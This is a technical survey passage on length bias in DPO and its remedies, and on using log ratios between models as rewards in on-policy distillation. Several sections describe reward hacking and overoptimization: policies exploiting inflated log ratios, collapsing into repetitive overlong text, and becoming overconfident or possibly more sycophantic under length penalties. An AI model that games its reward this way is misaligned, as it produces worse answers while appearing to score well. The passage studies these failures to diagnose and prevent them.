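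The log ratio accumulates over tokens, which could produce a figure of this size by itself. When two distributions differ only slightly, the variance of their log ratio is about twice the KL divergence. Suppose each token adds 0.01 nats to the log ratio on average, independently of the others, and responses average 160 tokens with a standard deviation of 150. Both length figures are roughly double those for the dialogue data. Length then explains about 41% of the variance, without any preference for long responses. The weak correlation on the preference data is harder to interpret. If those responses resemble the reference model's, accumulation should make the correlation negative, so a learned preference for length may be offsetting it.

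In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on samples from Pythia models of three sizes. Length explained much more of the log ratio in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more in runs that stayed closer to the reference model. The researchers hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies more on simple features such as length.

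Accumulation doesn't explain the second finding. In the rough calculation above, halving the KL divergence per token lowers the share of variance explained from 41% to 26%, while Rafailov and colleagues found a higher share at a lower KL divergence. This mismatch gives their hypothesis some support. But a high correlation doesn't mean the responses are long. Going by Park and colleagues' results, the runs closest to the reference model should have the shortest responses.

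### How a small gap in the data becomes a large one

The factor $1/\beta$ makes it plausible that a gap of only three or four tokens between chosen and rejected responses could double a model's response length. Suppose the reference model writes both responses in each pair and their rewards differ only slightly. A response's chance of winning is then about one half plus a quarter of the difference in reward, so the average length gap between chosen and rejected responses equals the covariance between length and reward under the reference model.

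The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. When $r/\beta$ is small, this changes the average length by the same covariance divided by $\beta$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|y| - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|y| \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}|y_w| - \mathbb{E}|y_l|\Big)$$

The same formula applies to any other trait. In the earlier example with a judge who slightly prefers long answers, 55% of the chosen answers and 45% of the rejected ones are long. At $\beta = 1$, the formula correctly predicts that the share of long answers rises by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it predicts an impossible rise of 100 points, while the true rise is 48 points. The formula is only a rough guide when $\beta$ is small, though lengths, unlike percentages, are not capped at 100.

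For Park and colleagues' datasets, it predicts these increases in average length:

| Dataset | Gap between chosen and rejected | Increase at $\beta = 0.5$ | Increase at $\beta = 0.1$ | Increase at $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 3.9 tokens | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| Summaries | 2.7 tokens | 5 | 27 | 54 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, dialogue responses would grow from about 78 tokens to 117, and summaries from about 37 to 64. These increases are somewhat smaller than the doubling Park and colleagues observed, but of the same order of magnitude. DPO can therefore make a model wordy even if it estimates the density ratio perfectly.

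The calculation is limited because the reference model didn't write the responses in these datasets, and real training may not reach the optimum. It also doesn't show that judges like length for its own sake, since the formula predicts the same growth if longer answers are preferred because they are more complete.

### The sum over tokens as a second cause

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO would favor length even if the data had no length bias. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, they expect DPO to overestimate its reward and learn more from that pair. When the chosen response is shorter, they expect the opposite. They consider this flaw specific to DPO, because an explicit reward model outputs a single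 number.

One step in this argument conflicts with the DPO loss, which gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, so overestimating the margin would make the pair count less. The conclusion can still hold, because chosen and rejected responses often both lose probability during training. Suppose every token in both has a log ratio of −0.02. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is −0.4 and the pair's weight is 0.60. If the lengths are swapped, the margin is +0.4 and the weight is 0.40. Pairs with a longer chosen response then count about one and a half times as much as pairs with a longer rejected one. With a flexible model and unlimited data, this would affect how training proceeds but not its final result.

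To demonstrate the effect, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They report that training on these subsets produced biased implicit rewards. But length alone predicts every label in these subsets, so any scorer trained on them should learn to use it. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of the sum from the effect of the data.

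Explicit reward models are a better control because they don't sum log ratios over tokens. Park and colleagues note that models trained against such rewards with reinforcement learning also became wordier, by more than the length gap in the preference data, so verbosity doesn't require a summed log ratio.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five explicit reward models on school math problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer (184 words on average) with a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether it is concise or padded, but none of the five did. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but scored the padded correct answer higher at a high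 rate. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise incorrect answer above a padded correct one.

Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long responses. The reversal most likely happened because the curation went too far. This suggests that the training data strongly influence the direction of the bias, which fits the explanation based on longer chosen responses.

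Limited capacity may add to the effect, because a network that can't represent the true reward may rely too heavily on a feature that helps in the most common pairs. The differences between Pythia models of different sizes are consistent with this, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from correlations on a policy's own samples.

If a judge that prefers long answers labels the training pairs, that preference becomes part of the reward that DPO learns. If the judge only evaluates the trained model, it can't make the responses longer, but it can make the extra length look like an improvement. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's win rates for a group of models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their responses. People labelled Park and colleagues' training data, so GPT-4 can't have caused the responses to grow, but it may be why the win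 rate peaked so early, when the responses had just become longer.

### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues' remedy, often called R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$, and repeating the derivation of DPO gives a loss with the margin

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

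If the chosen response is longer, the new term supplies part of the margin, so the pair gets less weight. The pair gets more weight if the chosen response is shorter.

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on how much of the preference for length is bias. A judge who prefers long answers 60% of the time acts as if they were worth 0.41 more reward. If the long answers are 50 tokens longer and no better, $\alpha = 0.0081$ cancels the bias exactly, and the policy writes long answers half the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, a small error in $\alpha$ has a large effect. With $\alpha = 0.006$ the policy writes long answers 74% of the time, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ only 28% of the time.

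In Park and colleagues' experiments, the length penalty kept responses close to the starting model's length. At the same $\beta$, the win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so these win rates probably understate the penalty's benefit.

The benefit was clearer when comparing runs with similar response lengths. Penalized runs with a small $\beta$ had higher win rates than runs at $\beta = 0.5$, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Their KL divergence was also significantly higher, so the policy had moved away from the reference model in ways other than length. The penalized model improved throughout a two-epoch dialogue run and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, at less than 40% of the KL divergence and almost half the length.

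But the penalty doesn't prevent overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added it to their summarization runs with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. They suggest that the penalty may even make the decline worse. DPO can therefore overoptimize traits other than length.

### Sampling or averaging the tokens

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, instead sums the log ratios of an equal number of tokens from each response. It draws the tokens at random, taking as many from each response as the shorter one contains. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token has a log ratio of 0.02. DPO's margin, before multiplying by $\beta$, is 6 − 2 = 4. SamPO uses 100 tokens from each, so its margin is 2 − 2 = 0. In tests on models of 2.8 to 13 billion parameters, Lu and colleagues report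 less verbosity and improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO.

They also considered averaging the log ratios, but preferred sampling because an average smooths out the variation between tokens. Other methods do average. SimPO scores a response by $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. For Limite 1B, Prignano and colleagues kept the reference model and used the average log ratio:

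$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \beta = 5$$

They chose this to keep the preference signal from favoring shorter or longer responses. The DPO stage was short, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each. Its effect on math scores depended on how many tokens the model could use:

| Benchmark | Before DPO, 64k tokens | Before DPO, 128k tokens | After DPO, 64k tokens | After DPO, 128k tokens |
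|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 91.3% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 64.7% | 66.5% | 62.4% | 74.2% |
| BeyondAIME | 57.2% | 59.4% | 52.3% | 66.0% |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 20.1% | 20.5% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Across all seven benchmarks, doubling the limit added at most 2.5 points before DPO, but between 5.6 and 13.8 points after it. Solutions probably became longer during the DPO stage, so more of them reached the lower limit, although some evaluation settings also differed between the two limits. If so, averaging did not stop solutions from getting longer. The added length may not be a fault, since extra reasoning can help on hard problems. These scores also can't isolate the effect of averaging, because they compare the model with its own earlier version and not with one trained on the usual sum.

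### What averaging does to the density ratio

With the usual sum, the fitted log ratio at the optimum is $r/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. With the average, that expression gives the log ratio per token, so the log ratio of the whole response is

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = |y|\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + c(x)\right)$$

The constant $c(x)$ still makes the probabilities sum to 1, but its effect now grows with length. Two equally good responses now get the same density ratio only if they are equally long. If a 100-token response has a ratio of 2, an equally good 300-token response has a ratio of 8.

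Suppose a prompt has two good responses and two bad ones, with one short and one long response of each kind. The judge ignores length and prefers a good response to a bad one 88% of the time, a reward gap of 2. With unlimited data, the two methods give these policies:

| Response | Tokens | Reference | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Averaged, $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
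| Good, long | 300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Bad, short | 100 | 0.25 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Bad, long | 300 | 0.25 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

Ordinary DPO treats the two good responses alike. The averaged version makes the long one almost twice as likely as the short one, because both gain the same amount per token and the long one has three times as many tokens. Averaging removes length from the score comparison but lets it affect the policy. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the example shows a possible side effect, not its likely size.

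Averaging also loosens the limit on how far the policy moves. Ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ almost stops pushing a pair apart at a difference of 50 nats. With averaging and $\beta = 5$, the same happens at a difference of 1 nat per token, or 5,000 nats in total for two responses of 5,000 tokens each.

SimPO has no reference model, so it doesn't estimate a ratio. SamPO's problem is that the number of tokens it uses from a response depends on the other response in the pair. For example, if three responses have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, the two longer ones each contribute 100 tokens when compared with the shortest, but 200 when compared with each other. Unless the two longer responses have equal rewards, no set of average log ratios can match all three reward differences.

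Of these remedies, only the length penalty keeps the usual interpretation of the log ratio. With the penalty, $\beta$ times the log ratio equals the reward minus $\alpha|y|$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

### Moving the bias elsewhere

A length penalty can also change other traits. By the same approximation as before, it shifts the average of any trait by about $-\alpha/\beta$ times that trait's covariance with length under the reference model. If long responses contain more expressions of doubt, for example, the penalty will make those expressions less frequent.

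In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of shift for normally distributed traits. They use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias moves the policy toward another without improving true quality.

They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, against an explicit reward model. For every 100 tokens in a response, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 from its reward. They ran each setting four times. These are the averages without the penalty and with the largest one:

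| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

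Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to hedging taking up tokens and reward models tending to score it lower. Fein and colleagues' tests support the claim about reward models. All five of their reward models scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer introduced by a statement of uncertainty. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

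The loss of accuracy is less well explained. It was much larger than the rise in confidence, and shorter answers may leave less room for recalling facts or reasoning. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that overconfidence made the answers worse.

This is indirect evidence about DPO, because the policy learned from an explicit reward model's scores of its own responses. But the same thing could happen with R-DPO. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, at its ideal optimum, R-DPO gives the same policy as subtracting a length penalty from ordinary DPO's implicit reward and optimizing again. Which other traits would change depends on how they vary with length in the reference model's responses.

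One possible side effect of a length penalty is more sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favor them.

Ranking accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs would not reveal such a change. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four reference models that have the same reward, correction and test data. All four get identical test scores, but the correction improves the true reward in two cases and lowers it in the other two. The proof also covers corrections applied directly to DPO's implicit reward. They expect the same limitation for methods that retrain the policy, such as R-DPO, SamPO and SimPO, but don't prove it separately.

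To find out what a correction did, developers need to sample from the models trained with and without it, then compare the responses on accuracy, confidence and sycophancy as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases, and none measured confidence in the trained policy's own responses.

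## Using a log ratio as the reward for further training

Developers can also use the log ratio of two finished models' probabilities as the reward for training a third model. Reward hacking is easier to define here than for DPO, where the implicit reward changes with the policy. Both models in the ratio are frozen, so the third model can earn more reward while its answers get worse, as with any fixed reward.

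### Distillation as reinforcement learning

The most common method of this kind is on-policy distillation (OPD), which trains a student model to imitate a teacher on text that the student writes. Training minimizes the KL divergence of the student $\pi$ from the teacher $\pi_T$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_T(y\mid x)\big]$$

This formula contains no reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, bring one in by adding and subtracting the log-probability of a third model, the reference. Minimizing the divergence is then the same as maximizing

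$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ and the log ratio of teacher to reference as the reward. The reference model cancels out, so any model can serve as the reference, and the optimal student is the teacher.

The reference model starts to matter when we multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$, which has the same effect as setting $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

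$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

This is the reference model at $\lambda = 0$ and the teacher at $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the student extrapolates past the teacher, in the direction from the reference model to the teacher.

If the teacher is the optimal policy from the three-response example, the reweighted values for A, B and C at $\lambda = 2$ are 0.06, 0.28 and 1.40. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives probabilities of about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The average reward rises from the teacher's 1.35 to 1.76. The normalizer, 1.75, is also the teacher's coverage coefficient, because at $\lambda = 2$ both are the sum of $\pi_T^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

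This improvement depends on the ratio being accurate for rare responses too. Suppose a fourth response, D, is worthless and has a probability of $e^{-20}$ under the reference model and $e^{-12}$ under the teacher. The teacher would write D about six times in a million, so the error hardly affects its output. But D's probability rises to 1% at $\lambda = 2$ and 93% at $\lambda = 3$. As $\lambda$ grows, the probability of the response with the highest ratio approaches 1, however rare that response is under both models.

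### How large the reward can get

As with any policy, the teacher's density ratio averages 1 under the reference model. If the ratio were above $e^t$ for more than a share $e^{-t}$ of the reference model's responses, the average would exceed 1. Therefore

$$P_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} > t\right) \le e^{-t}$$

For example, at most one in 22,000 of the reference model's responses can have a log ratio above 10.

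This bound matters because a KL penalty can fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high measured reward at a tiny KL divergence and still be no better than the reference model. For example, if errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, they exceed 10,000 once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average measured reward by at least 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.13 nats.

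The student can't get a high average reward from a log ratio without moving far from the reference model. The log ratio's average over the student's responses equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$, so it never exceeds the student's KL divergence from the reference model. An average reward of 100 would require a divergence of at least 100 nats.

But the bound limits only the size of the reward, not its accuracy. If the teacher writes long answers 60% of the time and the reference model 50%, no log ratio is above 0.2, yet at $\lambda = 2$ the student writes long answers 69% of the time. The bound also applies only to responses from the ratio's reference model, so it gives no guarantee for a student that starts from a different model.

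Extrapolation weakens the protection further. For $\lambda > 1$, the training objective equals

$$(\lambda-1)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

so distance from the reference model now raises the objective, and the normalizer can even be infinite. Suppose the teacher and the reference model both stop after any given token with a probability of 0.5%, so that their responses average 200 tokens. They differ only in their choice of words, by 0.01 nats per token. At $\lambda = 1.25$ the optimal student's responses average about 530 tokens. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the normalizer is infinite and there is no optimal student, because longer responses always increase the objective.

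The methods below avoid this problem by scoring each token only by its own log ratio, ignoring its effect on later tokens. Each next-token distribution then has its own normalizer, and in this example the average length barely changes.

### Experiments with extrapolation

Yang and colleagues trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math or code by reinforcement learning. They then distilled each copy back into the original model, which also served as the reference. Their extrapolating version, ExOPD, uses $\lambda = 1.25$. These are average accuracies on four math and three coding benchmarks:

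| Task and teacher | Student before | Teacher | OPD | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 15.4% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Code | 52.4% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Math, teacher trained for longer | 15.4% | 51.9% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| Code, teacher trained for longer | 52.4% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 64.3% |

Extra training alone doesn't explain why ExOPD beat the first math teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised that teacher only to 46.9%, while ExOPD reached 48.0% in 50 steps. But ExOPD's advantage shrank to 0.3 points with the math teacher that had trained for longer.

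ExOPD raised a 4-billion-parameter student to 45.3% on math, compared with 42.6% for OPD. The teacher had 30 billion parameters and scored 59.7%. The ratio here also includes differences between a large and a small model that are unrelated to quality. In a smaller test, using an earlier version of the teacher as the reference removed those differences and improved the results further.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, got much worse results when they tested ExOPD as a baseline for their own method. They also used $\lambda = 1.25$ and distilled teachers back into the models they came from:

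| Model | Student before | Teacher | OPD | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 39.0% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.8% | 65.6% | 59.2% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1% | 18.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

ExOPD ended below its teacher every time. But ordinary OPD also left three of the four students worse than before training, and on Llama it did far worse than ExOPD. Extrapolation therefore can't be the only problem in these runs.

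### Transferring a ratio to a stronger model

The student doesn't have to be related to the two models in the ratio. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a stronger model using the log ratio between a small model after and before reinforcement learning. Their method, Direct-OPD, penalizes the student's KL divergence from its own starting point $\pi_S$ with a coefficient $\alpha$, so the optimal student is proportional to $\pi_S\,(\pi_T/\pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}})^{1/\alpha}$, where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_{T,\mathrm{ref}}$ are the small model after and before reinforcement learning.

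In their main experiment, reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The ratio between its two versions improved three other models, two of which were already better than the teacher:

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
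| Qwen3 4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |

Ordinary distillation from the same teacher lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 test from 56.7% to about 50%. The student can therefore benefit from what reinforcement learning changed in a weaker model without copying that model's weaknesses. The transfer took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs, while a long reinforcement learning run on 32 GPUs took about 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 160 hours for the small one.

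The tail bound doesn't apply here, because the student's responses don't come from the small reference model. Suppose the student gives a response 10% of the time, while the small model almost never gives it, before or after reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning happens to raise the small model's tiny probability by a factor of 1,000, and the ratio for the student's other responses is about 1, then at $\alpha = 1$ the optimal student gives this response about 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues warn that log ratios become unreliable when both small models give a text a low probability.

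Their experiments also show that a higher reward need not mean better answers. A Qwen3 1.7B student trained on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved further in the direction favored by the ratio than one trained on responses of up to 2,000 tokens, but it scored lower on a validation set (45.6% versus 48.8%). The best value of $\alpha$ also differed between pairs of models, and the value that gave the highest reward did not always give the best accuracy. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust $\alpha$ during training, raising it when the average reward is positive and lowering it when it is negative.

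### Separating direction from distance

In ExOPD and Direct-OPD, a token with a larger log ratio moves the student further, even if the large value is an error. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) uses the ratio mainly to choose a direction and limits the distance separately. At each position in a response, it builds a target distribution for the next token and caps the target's KL divergence from the teacher's distribution at $\epsilon$, which is 1 nat in most of the experiments. The direction combines the teacher's difference from its own earlier version with the teacher's difference from the initial student.

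The cap limits how much probability the target can give to tokens that the teacher rarely uses. If the teacher gives a group of tokens a total probability of $\rho$, the target can give that group at most

$$\frac{\epsilon + \log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\rho$ equal to one in a million, this is 12%. However, the cap applies to each token separately. In the first experiment below, it was active at about a third of positions late in training, so over 1,000 tokens the target could still end up hundreds of nats from the teacher.

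Fang and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of Qwen3 models, with one training run for each result:

| Method | 8B teacher, 4B student | 4B teacher, 1.7B student | 30B teacher, 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.6% | 4.8% | 27.4% |
| OPD | 27.6% | 14.2% | 38.9% |
| ExOPD | 32.1% | 20.0% | 33.8% |
| Direct-OPD | 34.1% | 18.3% | 44.5% |
| D²-OPD | 47.2% | 22.3% | 46.3% |
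| Teacher | 77.8% | 34.7% | 78.4% |

In the first column, removing the cap lowered the D²-OPD score from 47.2% to 43.3%, while removing extrapolation lowered it to 34.2%, so extrapolation contributes much more of the gain than the cap does. Each of these students still scored well below its teacher.

### Failures caused by the ratio

Yang and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1.5$ could make results worse than $\lambda = 1.25$. They suggest that the student hacks the reward by favoring tokens whose log ratios are too high, but they did not test this explanation. Their students' responses also kept getting longer as $\lambda$ increased, which they think may be because the log ratio tends to grow with length.

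That tendency arises from summing over tokens, but their training scores each token only by its own ratio. A simpler explanation is that extrapolation also exaggerates the teacher's change in length. In their experiments, the teachers wrote longer responses than the reference model. If the reference model stops after each token with probability 1% and the teacher with probability 0.5%, their responses average 100 and 200 tokens. Extrapolating each token separately then gives an average of about 240 tokens at $\lambda = 1.25$ and 280 at $\lambda = 1.5$.

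Distillation can also collapse without extrapolation. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's responses reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

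Cui and colleagues traced the problem to the teacher's scores. Before training, they ranked the student's responses by the average log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The highest-scoring tenth contained more overlong and repetitive responses than the rest, and almost none of them were correct. In a different pair of models, where distillation worked, correct and shorter responses scored highest.

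Repetition may score well because it is easy to predict. After a few repetitions, both models give the next token a probability close to 1, so the log ratio is close to zero. On the student's ordinary text, the log ratio is negative on average. Repetition can therefore score higher than ordinary text even though the teacher rarely produces it. Ideal training would still make the student match the teacher, but real training updates the student one token at a time on whatever text the student has already written.

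Excluding responses that hit the limit from the loss raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning avoided the collapse and gave an average accuracy of 16.4%.

### Failures caused by sampling and tokenization

An alternative explanation for much of the lengthening is that the two models end their responses with different tokens. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same pair of Qwen3 models as Cui and colleagues. The base student ends its text with one special token, while the teacher usually ends with another. At the end of a response, the student initially gave its own end token a probability of about 0.8 and the teacher's end token about $10^{-11}$.

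Suppose the teacher gives its own end token a probability of 0.9 and the student's end token 0.001, while the student gives its own end token 0.8. When the student stops, its end token gets a score of $\log(0.001/0.8) = -6.7$, although both models give a high probability to ending the response there. Training therefore makes the student's end token less likely. The student almost never samples the teacher's end token, so it has little chance to learn to use it instead. In the experiment, the probability of the student's end token fell almost to zero.

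Adding up the probabilities of all end tokens before taking the ratio greatly reduced the lengthening in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, although Llama's responses remained clearly longer than the teacher's. In the example, the score becomes $\log(0.901/0.8) = 0.12$. Making the text generator stop at either token didn't help, because the scores stayed the same. The two Gemma models recognize the same end tokens but prefer different ones, so comparing their settings would not have revealed the problem.

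This result makes reward hacking a less likely cause of the collapse that Cui and colleagues reported, but doesn't rule it out. The success of supervised fine-tuning fits both explanations, because fine-tuning can reduce repetition and teach the student the teacher's end token. The ranking of the initial responses is harder to explain by end tokens alone, because one penalty of −6.7 changes the average over 1,000 tokens by less than 0.01.

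The mismatch may also have affected the comparison by Fang and colleagues, who distilled post-trained Qwen3 teachers into base students. D²-OPD trains directly on the teacher's most likely tokens, including ones the student never samples, so part of its advantage may come from the student learning when to stop.

Even after the end tokens were matched, responses with another model, K2-Horizon, became longer again late in training, and *When EOS Tokens Disagree* does not identify the cause. The paper does suggest a cause for the smaller increase early in training. In the full OPD objective, each additional token adds to the expected KL divergence from the teacher. Scoring every token separately leaves out the divergence that later tokens would add, which makes continuing look better than it should.

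Li and colleagues attribute ExOPD's poor results to sampling noise. Each update uses the log ratio of only the one token the student sampled, and extrapolation adds a term to the variance that grows with $(\lambda-1)^2$. They measured 12.6 times as much variance at $\lambda = 2$ as at $\lambda = 1$. High variance could explain failures at large $\lambda$, but not the poor results at 1.25. The variance is quadratic in $\lambda$, and they found its minimum near 1.14, so it should be about the same at 1.25 as at 1.03.

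Training can also collapse when developers combine distillation with a reward for correct answers. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the two signals push in opposite directions at about 40% of tokens, and that the gradient from the correct-answer reward can be thousands of times larger than the gradient from the teacher. This problem comes from how the two signals are combined, so a more accurate ratio would not necessarily solve it.

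### Rewards for single steps

In reinforcement learning on math problems, the model usually gets one reward for the final answer, which doesn't show which steps were good. Implicit process rewards divide the log ratio of a whole solution among its tokens or steps. In the three-response example, suppose B and C begin with the same token and A begins with a different one. The optimal policy gives the shared token a probability of 0.82 and the reference model gives it 0.50, so its log ratio is 0.50. The rest of C adds 0.48, for a total of 0.97, while the rest of B subtracts 0.52.

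If the probabilities are exact, the density ratio of an unfinished response is the average of the final density ratios over the reference model's possible completions. A step therefore gets a positive score when it raises this average.

Training on complete solutions constrains only each solution's total log ratio. If a correct two-step solution should have a total of 2, step scores of 1 and 1 fit as well as −3 and 5.

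The method of Gao and colleagues described earlier, here called the prefix method, avoids this by training the average log ratio at every point in a solution. Every point in a successful solution gets a positive label, even if some steps were wrong, because the label only records whether one attempt from that point succeeded. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a token is the change in the running total of the log ratio.

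Gao and colleagues tested these rewards alongside the usual reward for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks:

| Base model | Correct answers only | With DPO log ratio | With prefix method | Prefix method, also scoring unsampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 34.3% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
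| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

Adding the DPO log ratio lowered accuracy for two of the four models. The prefix method improved on the correct-answer reward for all four, though only slightly for the Llama models. In the last column, the method also scores likely tokens that the policy didn't choose, which is possible because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token.

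A prefix score depends on which policy finishes the solution, since a better policy can recover from a prefix where a weaker one would fail. Gao and colleagues therefore keep retraining the scorer on new solutions from the current policy. Retraining can also correct the scorer's errors when the policy starts to exploit them, whereas a ratio between two frozen models keeps its errors throughout training.
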